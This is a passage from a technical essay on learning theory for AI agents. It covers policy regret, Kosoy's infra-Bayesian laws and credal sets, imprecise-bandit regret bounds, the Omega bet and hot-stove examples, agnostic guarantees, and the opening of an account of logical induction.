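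Always pressing B would have incurred no loss, so the bird's policy regret is 9999. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts. The hindsight benchmark of Tian and colleagues has the same defect because it assumes the opponent would have played the same way against a different agent.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment, because the first action may be a trap. Arora and colleagues show that the problem becomes manageable if losses depend only on the last m actions as well as the current one. The agent repeats each action for a block of τ steps and learns only from the block's average loss. Earlier choices then affect at most m steps of each block. If the original algorithm has a regret of R(J) over J rounds, policy regret over T steps is at most

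τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

With R(J) = √J, m = 1, a million steps and blocks of 100, the bound is about 20,000, or 0.02 per step. But the comparison is only with repeating one action forever, and in many environments past actions affect outcomes indefinitely.

### Kosoy's assessment

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes non-realizable reinforcement learning as "much less understood" than prediction, and mentions the bound of Zanette and colleagues as one of the few results. That description was fair in 2023 and still is. The Littlestone dimension determines which classes can be learned in online classification, whether or not the class contains a true hypothesis. But for agents that learn by acting, Jia and colleagues wrote that the field was "still far from a rigorous understanding", and newer results on opponents fill only part of the gap.

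Lack of knowledge explains only part of the difference. Du and colleagues, Tian and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues each proved that guarantees like those for prediction are impossible in their settings. Guarantees for agents therefore need either stronger assumptions or easier benchmarks.

Kosoy also argues that Bayes-optimality is no substitute for such a guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent does well on average over its hypotheses, and it is unclear why this should help in the actual universe, which is not one of them. A small example supports this. Suppose lever A gives seeds half the time, and the bird considers two hypotheses about lever B and a lamp that has no effect on the seeds:

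- Under ν₁, B gives seeds 90% of the time and the lamp never lights.
- Under ν₂, B gives seeds 10% of the time and the lamp lights at one step in a thousand.

In reality, B gives seeds 90% of the time and the lamp lights at one step in a thousand, so ν₁ is wrong only about the lamp, by 0.001. But the first flash reduces ν₁'s weight to zero. From then on, the Bayes-optimal bird presses A forever and loses 0.4 seeds per press, however patient it is. The constant C would therefore have to be at least 400. If the lamp lit a tenth as often, C would have to be at least 4000, so no single constant works for all classes.

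The example depends on how one measures distance. In Kullback-Leibler divergence, ν₁ is infinitely far from the truth, because it assigns probability zero to something that happens. If ν₁ assigned the lamp a one-in-a-million chance of lighting, the evidence from B's seeds would outweigh the flashes and the bird would stay with B. But with a thousand such independent lamps, the flashes would outweigh the seeds again, and a camera image contains far more irrelevant detail. The lamps would not affect the algorithm of Zanette and colleagues if they were not among its features, because it fits only rewards and values. It also adds an allowance for I to its margins of error, so it does not converge to certainty in a false model as the data accumulate.

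## Infra-Bayesian hypotheses that describe only part of the world

The bird that gave up on lever B was right about the seeds and wrong only about the lamp. It could not keep the correct part of its hypothesis, because a Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the levers and leave out the lamp. For example, it can say that A gives seeds half the time, B gives them 90% of the time, and the lamp may do anything. This hypothesis is exactly true in the bird's world, and the lamp's flashes are never evidence against it.

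### Sets of distributions

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis that describes only part of the world is a set of probability distributions. For one toss of a coin, it might contain every distribution in which heads has a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such a set a credal set if it is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members). Economists and statisticians had used credal sets for decades before infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy said on AXRP that the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism was to connect them with reinforcement learning.

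For an infinite sequence of bits, the hypothesis "every even bit is 0, and the odd bits may be anything" is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to zeros in the even places. In some of these distributions the odd bits are coin tosses, in others the binary digits of pi, and in others a sequence that no program can compute. The learner does not have to list these possibilities, because the whole set has a short description.

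A Bayesian who averages over the members of the set still makes definite predictions about the odd bits, as Kosoy told Daniel Filan. Suppose the Bayesian can bet on the next odd bit, winning 1.1 for a correct guess and losing 1 for a wrong one. Whatever weights the Bayesian uses, the average gives the next odd bit some probability p of being 1. Either p or 1 − p is at least one half, so one of the two guesses has an expected gain of at least 0.05, and the Bayesian always bets. If the source of the odd bits can predict each guess and produce the opposite bit, the Bayesian loses every time.

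In the credal set, the probability that an odd bit is 1 can be anything from 0 to 1. Either guess has a worst-case expected loss of 1, so a learner that goes by the worst case declines to bet on the odd bits. It still bets on the even bits, where every distribution in the set gives the same probabilities.

### Laws and Murphy

A hypothesis for an agent must also account for actions. Kosoy and Appel now call such a hypothesis a law. After every history and action, a law specifies a credal set that must contain the distribution of the next observation. A law that permits only one distribution in every situation is an ordinary environment. In Appel and Kosoy's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but the people in the house may react to it in ways that only a set of distributions can cover.

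To judge a policy under a law, the agent imagines an opponent called Murphy, who knows the policy and always picks from the permitted distributions so as to make the agent's lifetime loss as high as possible. For a policy π and a law Λ, let

W(π, Λ) = the highest expected L of π in any environment that obeys Λ.

This is the worst-case loss. Infra-Bayesian regret compares it with the best that any policy can achieve against the same Murphy:

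Reg(π, Λ) = W(π, Λ) − (lowest W of any policy under Λ).

Take two laws for the bird's levers:

- Under Λ₁, lever A gives seeds with a probability between 50% and 60%, and B with a probability between 30% and 90%.
- Under Λ₂, A's probability is between 20% and 60%, and B's is between 60% and 80%.

Under Λ₁, the worst-case loss is 0.5 for always pressing A and 0.7 for always pressing B. A is the best choice, so always pressing B has a regret of 0.2. Under Λ₂, B is the best choice, with a worst-case loss of 0.4, and always pressing A has a regret of 0.4.

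The agent has an ordinary prior, except that it gives weights to laws instead of environments. It picks the policy with the lowest weighted average of worst-case losses. If the bird gives each law a weight of one half and cares only about the next press, pressing A guarantees an average of 0.35 seeds (half of 0.5 plus half of 0.2) and pressing B guarantees 0.45, so the bird presses B.

### From minimax regret to the worst case

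Kosoy's 2016 proposal already used sets of distributions, which she called incomplete models, but it used a different decision rule, from the statistician Leonard Savage. For each distribution in the set, the agent calculates how far each strategy falls short of the best strategy for that distribution. It then chooses the strategy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

The two rules can lead to different choices. Under Λ₁, a bird that presses A once may miss out on up to 0.4 seeds (if A's rate is 50% and B's is 90%), while one that presses B may miss out on up to 0.3 (if A's rate is 60% and B's is 30%). The bird should therefore press B under Savage's rule, but A under the worst-case rule. If the bird can randomize, it should press B with probability 4/7 under Savage's rule, which reduces the largest expected shortfall to 0.17.

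Kosoy considered the worst-case rule in 2016 and rejected it because it fails on ordinary bandit problems. If a single set contains every possible combination of seed rates, it includes a world in which no lever ever gives a seed. Every policy then has the same worst case, so the agent has no reason to prefer a lever that has given a seed a thousand times.

Appel set out to write up these ideas in 2020. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the mathematical details did not work out, and Kosoy then found a more general theory that replaced them. This theory does use the worst-case rule, but it avoids the problem with bandits by splitting the one large set into many laws and applying the rule within each. If "B gives seeds 90% of the time" is its own law, its worst case is 0.9 seeds per press, and an agent with low regret under this law has to find lever B. Regret is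 still defined by Savage's comparison with a better-informed agent, but that agent now knows only the law, not the distribution that Murphy picks. The sequence also adds structure to the agent's beliefs so that it can update them without abandoning its original plan, whereas the 2016 agent had to fix its whole policy in advance.

### The guarantee

Suppose the true environment μ obeys a law Λ in the agent's class. Then μ is one of the environments Murphy could have picked, so

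expected L of π in μ ≤ W(π, Λ) = (lowest W of any policy under Λ) + Reg(π, Λ).

As before, the class is learnable if regret can shrink to zero as γ approaches 1. In that case, a patient agent does at least as well in the long run as someone who knew Λ from the start could ensure. Matolcsi notes in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* that, as in the classical case, the policies that are optimal for a prior learn any countable learnable class if the prior gives every law in it positive weight.

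The agent still needs a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis no longer has to describe the whole environment. An environment too complex for the agent to simulate may still obey a law that the agent can easily handle. In matching pennies, for instance, the law that the opponent may do anything is true of every opponent. A player who uses this law as a hypothesis and can randomize in secret breaks even without modeling the opponent's strategy.

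Usually several laws are true at once, and the guarantee holds for each of them. If lever A gives seeds 55% of the time and B 70%, the environment obeys both Λ₁ and Λ₂. Someone could ensure 0.5 seeds per press knowing only Λ₁, or 0.6 knowing only Λ₂, so the agent will get at least about 0.6 in the long run. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent built for the worst case therefore also takes advantage of friendly environments, to the extent that some law in its class describes what is good about them. Always pressing B would give 0.7 here, but neither law guarantees that much.

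### Learning while Murphy interferes

Λ₁ and Λ₂ are infra-bandits, laws in which the permitted distributions depend only on the latest action. Murphy can still mislead the agent by changing the actual probabilities from one press to the next, as long as they stay within the intervals.

Even so, every class of infra-bandits is learnable with a simple policy. The bird presses the lever with the higher average so far and occasionally tries the other one, less and less often but without ever stopping. Suppose Λ₁ is true. Whatever Murphy does, each press of A gives seeds with a probability of at least 50%, so by the law of large numbers A's average ends up at 0.5 or more, up to an error that shrinks to zero. The bird keeps pressing B only while B's average is at least as good as A's. Its overall average therefore cannot stay below 0.5, and even someone who knew Λ₁ could not guarantee more than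 that.

Murphy might try to lure the bird to B by setting B's rate to 90% for the first 1000 presses and then lowering it to 30%. If A's average is 0.5, the bird keeps pressing B for about 2000 more presses, until B's average has also fallen to 0.5. By then it has collected about 900 seeds at the high rate and 600 at the low one. That makes 1500 seeds in 3000 presses, as many as it would have collected at A's average rate.

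Matolcsi reports that Kosoy proved a more general result for laws with finitely many hidden states. A class of such laws is learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. Traps remain a problem because every ordinary environment is also a law, so the pair of environments in which the first move leads to heaven or hell is still unlearnable.

If the agent has only a few actions, older algorithms already provide this guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, mention Exp3, a version of exponential weights for agents that see only the results of their own actions. Its regret relative to the best fixed action grows roughly as √T over T rounds, even against an adversary. The action that is best under the true law earns at least its worst-case reward on average, however Murphy behaves, so an agent that does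 about as well as the best fixed action also earns about what the law ensures. Credal sets add something new when there are too many actions to try one by one.

### Regret bounds

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025, first released in 2024) proved a bound for infinitely many actions. One example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and both cross a third road. The average number of leisure trips residents make and the average number of drivers on the third road are fixed but unknown. How the leisure trips divide between beach and cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights.

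Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 300 trips on the third road, and each set of lights has a 60-second cycle. If every light is green for 30 seconds and red for 30, a driver waits 7.5 seconds per crossing on average. Drivers on the third road cross twice, so the total wait is 150 minutes, wherever the residents go. Giving the beach road 40 seconds of green and the cinema road 20 would reduce the total to 117 minutes if everyone goes to the beach, but raise it to 217 if everyone goes to the cinema. A worst-case planner who knows the two averages therefore prefers the even setting. The learner has to discover the averages but doesn't have to predict where the residents will go.

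Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that still fit the data, finds the one with the highest guaranteed reward, and repeats the best action for that hypothesis. If the average outcome fits the hypothesis, the agent's reward is close to the guaranteed level or above it. If it does not fit, the algorithm can rule out a substantial share of the remaining hypotheses, which can happen only a limited number of times. Up to constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow, the regret after N rounds is at most

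(R/S) · d² · c^(5/6) · √N,

where d is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and c is the number of equations that each hypothesis imposes on the average outcome. The number of actions does not appear.

R depends on how the equations are scaled, and S measures how sharply they cut through the space of possible outcomes. Suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis confines the average outcome to a horizontal line. A line through the middle gives Murphy a range of 1 on either side, and shifting it by 0.005 hardly changes that. A line at height 0.995 gives Murphy a range of only 0.1 on either side, and shifting it up by 0.005 leaves a single point. Near the edge, a tiny error about the hypothesis greatly changes what Murphy can do, and S is close to 0. Kosoy's master's thesis shows that any bound of this kind must depend on both R and S.

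The √N rate is the same as for ordinary bandits, but the factor multiplying it can be large. In another of Kosoy's examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medication every month. Two of the symptoms follow rules with five unknown constants, and the third is unpredictable. Here d is 10, c is 5, S is 1 and R is at most 12, so the factor is about 4600. Rewards in this setting typically span a range of at most 2, but even ignoring other constant factors, the bound on average regret takes 21 million months to fall below 1. So although the theorem shows that the problem is learnable, it doesn't show that a patient would benefit.

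It also requires the hypotheses to be equations. Kosoy found that hypotheses that only limit the expected reward, such as "at least 0.6", often have poor regret bounds. Exp3 can handle them if there are few actions, as in the bird's case.

Appel and Kosoy reduced the factor d² to d in 2025, which makes the bound for the doctor about ten times smaller. Their method also covers a much wider range of problems. It chooses actions that either earn a good reward or help distinguish the hypotheses, and its forecasts come from a kind of prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. If a hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it, its bettor makes money. Another bettor, a pessimistic one, profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. It is needed because a forecast can be consistent with a true law and still be too high. For example, if the law is that an action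 yields at least 0.7 and the action actually yields 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is too high but does not violate the law.

The same method gives their improvement on the bound of Tian and colleagues for unknown opponents, but the new bound grows faster with the number of states. With 5 states, 2 actions and rewards on the same scale, the new bound is lower only after about 156,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 20 states, it is lower only after 2.6 billion episodes.

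Neither paper gives an efficient algorithm. Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case of linear equations in which both the actions and the outcomes form a ball. Their regret bound was of order T^(2/3), and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that small changes make the problem NP-hard. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural way to represent probabilities over a finite list of observations. In that case, finding the best action is hard even for an agent that knows the true law.

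### The Omega bet

Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to show what can happen to an agent without credal sets. There are two yes-no questions, and the answer to each is independently yes with probability one half. An agent called Omega picks one to ask. The other player can answer yes, answer no or decline to bet, and wins 1.1 for a correct answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. Omega is good at predicting both the true answers and what the player will say.

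Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his answer does not influence the truth. He expects to be right half the time and to gain 0.05 per round, so he bets. But Omega asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so his real expected payoff is

¼ · 1.1 − ¾ · 1 = −0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has the same beliefs about each question but leaves open how Omega chooses which one to ask. Her credal set includes the possibility that Omega asks a question whose answer is no whenever such a question exists. In that case, always saying yes has an expected payoff of −0.475. Every other fixed plan for answering has an equally bad worst case. Declining has a payoff of 0, so she declines.

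In Ingrid's set, the probability that the correct answer to Omega's question is yes ranges from ¼ to ¾. The forum post *Imprecise Probability I* interprets such a range as a pair of prices. Ingrid would pay up to 0.25 for a ticket worth 1 if the answer is yes, and sell one for 0.75 or more. The gap between the prices reflects how adversarial the other side may be. Omega in effect offers the ticket for 1/2.1, or about 0.48, which is between Ingrid's two prices, so she does not trade.

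Gelb calls the bet a Dutch book, but it doesn't meet her definition, which is a series of bets that look fair in advance but guarantee a loss. Bob wins a quarter of the rounds on average and could win them all, so a loss is never certain. After 100 rounds he has lost 47.5 on average and has less than a one in a million chance of being ahead. Philosophers also use Dutch books to show that a person's probabilities contradict each other, and for that purpose the bookmaker needs no special knowledge. Here Omega has to know the answers, and Bob's probabilities are consistent. His mistake is a false belief about how Omega chooses the questions.

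Bob never learns to decline the bet if every hypothesis in his class treats the truth as independent of his answer. As with the odd bits, any mixture of these hypotheses gives at least one of the two answers a 50% or higher chance of being correct, so the bet still looks good to him after 10,000 rounds and a loss of about 4750.

An ordinary class of bandits has no such restriction. It includes an environment in which a player who answers wins a quarter of the time, whether he says yes or no, and this correctly forecasts Bob's results. If Bob gives this hypothesis a prior weight of 1% and otherwise expects to win half his bets, each loss multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 1.5, and each win halves them. If he cares only about the next round, he stops betting once the hypothesis has a weight of about 10%, because his estimated chance of winning is then below 1/2.1. On average,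 he stops after about 18 rounds, having lost 8 or 9 units.

Gelb acknowledges that Bob can escape by dropping the assumption that his answer does not affect the truth, but calls the result an odd causal structure. It is odd if Bob believes that his answers change the facts, but an environment in reinforcement learning only predicts what follows each action. Bob can use it without any theory of why his answers tend to be wrong.

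Ingrid's refusal also depends on the assumption that she has no coin Omega cannot predict. With such a coin, she could answer at random and be right half the time whichever question Omega asks. This plan would have an expected gain of 0.05 under every distribution in her set, so she should bet. Bob could do the same, since at first he considers both answers equally good. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* rules out such coins by treating all policies as deterministic, partly because an agent inside its world cannot assume that nothing else can read its random bits.

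## How far the infra-Bayesian guarantee reaches

Ingrid could decline Omega's bet because her credal set included the way Omega chose its questions. If the set had left that out, she would have been as exposed as Bob. So an infra-Bayesian agent still needs a true hypothesis, even though *Infra-Bayesianism*, the LessWrong forum's index of posts on the theory, presents it as a way to solve the grain-of-truth problem.

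### A weaker realizability condition

Appel and Kosoy call a law true if the real environment obeys it. The two realizability conditions are then:

- Bayesian: the true environment is one of the hypotheses.
- Infra-Bayesian: the true environment obeys at least one of the laws.

The Bayesian condition is the special case in which each law permits only one distribution. The infra-Bayesian condition is trivial to satisfy, because a designer can always add the law "anything may happen", which every environment obeys. On AXRP, Kosoy said that if the real world is inside one of the sets, "you will learn this fact and exploit it", but some of these facts are of little use. If anything may happen, the levers may never give another seed, so the lowest worst-case loss is 1, the highest loss possible. If this is the only true law in the bird's class, the guarantee doesn't rule out any loss.

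The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the best true law in the class. This improves on the Bayesian condition because a law can allow for a small error that never goes away. Suppose lever B gives seeds 69% of the time. The hypothesis "exactly 70%" is false, and its excess log loss grows without limit. But if the class contains the laws "at least 50%", "at least 60%", "at least 70%" and so on, the best true law is "at least 60%", which guarantees 0.60 seeds per press. The guarantee is below the true rate only because of rounding, and with laws one percentage point apart it would be 0.69.

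### The square-free sequence

Even the law under which anything may happen is sometimes enough to rule out a flaw in an agent. Suppose an agent's loss depends only on its own actions, with a loss of 0 for action X and 1 for action Y, and the agent plays Y for as long as its observations alternate. Murphy can make it lose 1 on every turn by alternating the observations forever, so an agent with low regret under this law cannot have this flaw.

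*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* examines a harder version, in which Y still carries a loss of 1 but observing a 1 carries a loss of 10. Alternating gives the agent an average loss of 6 per turn (5 from the observations and 1 from Y), while showing a 1 every time gives it a loss of 10. Murphy therefore has no reason to trigger the flaw, and the flaw adds nothing to the worst-case loss.

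To rule it out, the agent needs a law that limits Murphy's alternatives. Matolcsi returns to the sequence with 1s only at square-free positions (those not divisible by a square greater than 1). The flawed agent plays Y as long as it sees this sequence and X after the first deviation. No law with finitely many hidden states gives the sequence exactly, but a simple one captures most of it: every fourth bit and every ninth bit is 0, and the others may be anything. The share of positions this leaves free is

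1 − 1/4 − 1/9 + 1/36 = 2/3,

where the last term corrects for positions divisible by both 4 and 9. The share of square-free numbers is 6/π², or about 0.61. Under this law, Murphy can do one of two things to the flawed agent:

- Show a 1 at every free position. This costs the agent 10 · 0.667 = 6.67 per turn. The agent switches to X after position 25, where the two sequences first differ.
- Show the square-free sequence. This costs 10 · 0.608 for the observations and 1 for playing Y, or 7.08 in total.

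The second is worse for the agent. Always playing X has a worst case of 6.67, so the flawed policy's long-run regret is at least 0.41 per turn, however patient the agent is. An agent that learns a class containing this law therefore cannot have the flaw, even though the class does not contain the true sequence.

The argument works because the gap between 0.667 and 0.608, multiplied by 10, is less than the loss of 1 unit from the flaw. A law that fixed only every fourth bit would leave 75% of positions free, and Murphy would again prefer to show 1s. The less the flaw matters relative to everything else, the more detailed the law has to be. If observing a 1 carried a loss of 100, a law of this type would have to fix the multiples of the squares of the first seven primes. Its pattern would repeat every 260 billion turns, while the original law's repeats every 36.

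### What low regret still permits

An agent whose class contains only infra-bandits has no law about alternation, and it can still have the original flaw. Suppose it plays Y as long as the observations alternate, apart from occasional tries of X, and follows a good learning rule once the pattern breaks. If a law limits the probability of a 1 to 99% after Y, alternation lasts about 200 turns at most on average, which a patient agent can afford. If Murphy can show 1s almost every time after either action, doing so hurts the agent more than alternating. Regret is therefore low under every infra-bandit, yet in a world that really alternates, the agent plays Y on nearly every turn. (In Matolcsi's version, the agent never tries X while the pattern lasts. That policy would have high regret under a law that forbids 1s after X, so the occasional tries are needed.)

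False promises in Morse code can mislead the agent through the same reasoning. Suppose the only laws that require Murphy to send such messages also require Murphy to keep the promises. An agent that sees a message infers that a less constrained Murphy would have used those bits to show more 1s. It concludes that the promise is binding and plays Y. Matolcsi thinks a prior favouring simple laws might prevent this, as it might for a classical agent.

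People learn that a stove burns without having a model of the whole world, and infra-Bayesianism was supposed to give agents the same ability. He also tells a story about an agent that has learned that the stove always burns its hand. It has no model of anything else, so it expects the worst. When the rain stops, it suspects Murphy of trying to lure it to the stove, and stays away. Then it finds a coin. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so Murphy would not have allowed both just to burn it. The agent has no plan for such good luck, and it touches the stove.

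A numerical example shows why low regret allows this. Suppose the agent's law says that touching the stove always causes a burn, which adds a loss of 1, and that the rest of the day may add any loss from 0 to 10. The agent touches the stove whenever the loss from the rest of the day is below 9. Its total loss is then below 10 on days when it touches the stove and at most 10 on other days. The worst case is 10, the same as for an agent that never touches the stove, so the policy has zero regret. If the rest of the day always adds a loss of 6 in reality, this agent burns its hand every day.

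The guarantee limits only total loss, so an agent that is doing better than the limit can still incur avoidable losses until it reaches the limit. A more informative law would prevent this. If the class also contained the true law "the stove burns, and the loss over the rest of the day is at most 6.5", the same policy would have a worst-case loss of 7.5 under that law and a regret of 1.

This suggests giving the agent many laws of the form "the stove burns, and everything else causes an average loss of at most c", for different values of c. Matolcsi considers this the best proposal he has heard, but doubts that it works, because the law has to specify the period over which to take the average. With any fixed period, a world whose good and bad stretches keep getting longer, such as the doubling blocks of heads and tails, eventually violates every useful law of this kind. The period could instead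 be the agent's whole life, weighted by the discount factor γ, but then the law would change with γ, and a class of such laws may not be learnable. For example, suppose the law is that a stove burns you for the first half of your life and turns things to gold after that. Testing it takes half your life, however long you live. A law with a fixed number of burns does not have this problem, because a patient enough agent loses little overall by testing it.

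### Exploration and stronger conditions

Kosoy replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post that an agent might touch the stove to explore, because to learn anything it has to test hypotheses under which touching the stove is sometimes good. Kosoy wrote that early experiments with chemicals may have looked just as foolish, but they led to fertilizers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent had finished exploring, since the stove had already burned it many times. He accepted that the behaviour might be unavoidable, but still found it strange that the weather could remove an agent's reason to avoid a known harm.

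The agent with the zero-regret policy above touches the stove on every lucky day. Exploration doesn't explain this, because an exploring agent would touch the stove less and less often.

Kosoy then conceded that a regret bound does not rule this out, but argued that natural algorithms would avoid it. One example is UCB (upper confidence bound), which acts on optimistic estimates of uncertain options. An infra-Bayesian version would occasionally choose a hypothesis that fits the data so far and follow the best policy for it. It would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile, provided the "best policy" is a sensible one. But under the law in the example, touching the stove on lucky days is one of the best policies.

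To exclude such policies, Kosoy proposed a stronger condition, that the agent converge to a robustly optimal policy for the true law. A policy is robustly optimal for a law if it is the limit of policies that are optimal when the law includes a little noise. With noise, some days go well by accident, whatever Murphy wants. Touching the stove on those days raises the expected loss, so only the policy of never touching it is robustly optimal.

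In a later comment, Kosoy withdrew this proposal, saying it "makes no sense". Several laws can be true at once, and in general no single policy is optimal for all of them. A weaker requirement is that the agent converge to a policy that is robustly optimal for some refinement of a true law, where a refinement is a law that permits less. Kosoy found a problem with this too. Suppose observation p has loss 0 and q has loss 1, while action a has loss 0 and b has loss 0.1. If anything may happen, always playing a is the only robustly optimal policy. But under a refinement in which b leads to p instead of q, it can be robustly optimal to play b after seeing p. The weaker requirement would therefore allow an agent to accept the extra loss from b in a world where b has no effect.

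Kosoy considered adding a law that observations never depend on actions, since always playing a is the only robustly optimal policy for every refinement of that law. But she guessed that the condition would be consistent only if the agent could randomize without Murphy observing it, which would give up at least part of the theory's treatment of problems in which someone predicts the agent's choices. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to keep touching the stove sometimes, because there is always some possible way that this helps. No theorem supports the hope that natural algorithms behave well, and the exchange did not settle what such a theorem should state.

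### Agnostic bounds as laws

An agent whose laws are all slightly false, or true but uninformative, could still have an agnostic guarantee, which depends on the distance from the truth to the nearest hypothesis. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* shows how to express such a guarantee in infra-Bayesian terms. Let ν be an ordinary environment in the class, and d(ν, μ) the distance from ν to another environment μ. Murphy may now choose any environment at all, but has to pay for the distance. In terms of losses, the new law Λ_ν has the worst case

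W(π, Λ_ν) = the highest value, over all μ, of (expected L of π in μ) − d(ν, μ).

This law is more general than a set of distributions, because it attaches a price to each one. If μ is the true environment, it follows that

expected L of π in μ ≤ (lowest W of any policy under Λ_ν) + Reg(π, Λ_ν) + d(ν, μ).

The regret term shrinks to zero if the agent learns the law, and the distance remains as the price of having a false model.

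This can help the bird that gave up lever B after one flash of the lamp and so lost 0.4 seeds per press. Let ν be the bird's best hypothesis, under which the lamp never lights. At each step, let Murphy's penalty be the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any event at that step. If Murphy makes the lamp flash with certainty at one step, the penalty is 1 at that step, and a bird that gives up lever B loses 0.4 at every later step. With γ = 0.999 and losses scaled as before, Murphy's total penalty is 0.001, and Murphy gains about 0.4. Giving up lever B after a flash therefore has a regret of about 0.4 under the new law, and a bird that learns the law will not do it. The real lamp lights at one step in a thousand, so the distance is 0.001, and the bird's long-run loss is at most about 0.101 instead of 0.5.

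How useful the guarantee is depends on the choice of distance d. Kosoy notes that if d is total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, then Λ_ν is ν. But if the events include whole histories, this guarantee is nearly worthless for persistent errors. After 10,000 steps the real lamp has almost certainly lit at least once, which is impossible under ν. The distance is therefore close to 1, which is also the largest possible loss.

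The restatement also fills a gap in the agnostic theory. Kosoy saw no way for Bayes-optimality to imply an agnostic bound, and no obvious agnostic version of regret averaged over a prior. Infra-Bayesianism has versions of both Bayes-optimality and averaged regret. An agent can put a prior on the laws Λ_ν and minimize the weighted average of their worst cases, and if the class is learnable, it will satisfy the agnostic bound. The agent still needs some hypothesis close to the truth and an algorithm that can learn these laws in a reasonable time.

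### Whether a rich enough class exists

All these guarantees depend on the class of laws. The main hope, as Matolcsi understands it, is that a class small enough for an agent to use could still contain a good enough law for every environment the agent is likely to meet. He calls this a promising direction but expects the class would have to be very broad and its laws very detailed. He is sceptical that theory can settle this, because so much depends on what counts as a "realistic" class.

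Designers cannot avoid the problem by hardcoding the laws they know. In a comment on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Kosoy points out that people need learning algorithms because they don't know much of what the agent should learn, and because hardcoding what they do know would take too much work. The hypothesis class therefore has to be "extremely broad and mostly uninformative".

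*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that a suitable prior over environments or laws should favour simple hypotheses and be rich enough for sophisticated models of the real world. An agent should be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in a feasible amount of time. If there are no traps, there should also be a feasible learning algorithm with a good regret bound. Known priors that allow efficient learning don't meet all these requirements. They usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and they cover, for example, only environments that have few states or are linear in known features. A world of just 20 objects with 10 possible states each already has 10²⁰ states. Kosoy hopes to find a language that describes large environments by combining small parts. One such language mentioned in the paper has two ways of combining parts, and the time needed to compute the best policy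 grows only polynomially with the length of the description.

Replying to Matolcsi, Kosoy called the existence of a rich and tractable prior "a natural assumption" and gave two reasons. First, a version of Solomonoff's prior with limits on computation almost works. It is intractable only because P ≠ NP, or more precisely because some problems seem to be hard even on average, and Kosoy thinks a variation of the prior might well avoid this complicated obstacle. Second, fairly simple deep learning algorithms do well in many different domains. Kosoy expects this to have a mathematical explanation, probably in the form of such a prior, and suggests in the *Agenda* that transformers may already be learning with one.

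The first reason is weak. Few would expect a prior over all short, fast programs to be tractable, and the obstacle also arises in much simpler problems, such as the robust bandits that Kosoy and Pathak proved NP-hard. Deep learning is better evidence because it shows that feasible algorithms can find a great deal of structure in the real world, which counts against the idea that any useful class must be too large to learn. But a network can predict well on average without bounding how bad things can get, and the square-free and hot-stove examples require laws whose worst case is close to what really happens. Deep learning also succeeds without credal sets, so a prior that explained it might consist of ordinary environments rather than laws.

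## Logical induction as a rival answer

To use the hypothesis "the world runs program p" without running p, a learner needs probabilities for p's outputs, and ordinary probability theory doesn't supply them. If A implies B, the theory requires B to be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 without calculating anything. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a way to assign probabilities before the calculation is finished. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents this method as a partial solution to the problem. The method's guarantees don't require a true hypothesis, so it is also a rival to infra-Bayesianism.

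### Prices and traders

Each day, every logical sentence has a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow deductive process keeps adding theorems to a list. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic.

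Programs called traders buy and sell shares at each day's prices. A trader is efficient if it computes its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Since a trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has settled, Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every "world", meaning every assignment of true and false that the theorems published so far allow. A trader exploits the prices if the value of its holdings, over all days and all such worlds, is bounded below but not above. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits them.

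Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" costs $0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. Its profit then grows by $0.50 a day forever, so these prices violate the criterion. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is provable, then 10 shares of A at $0.20 and 10 of B at $0.30 cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every remaining world.

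### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every computable deductive process. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders and combines them into one firm, which the k-th trader joins on day k. The firm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and the algorithm scales down any trade that could push a copy's losses past its budget. The copy of the k-th trader with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b) in the firm. With these weights, the firm can lose at most $2 in total, so if any single trader could exploit the prices, the firm could too.

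The algorithm therefore only has to find prices at which the firm makes almost no money. It considers how many shares the firm would buy at each possible set of prices and adjusts every price by the rule

new price = old price + shares the firm would buy at the old prices,

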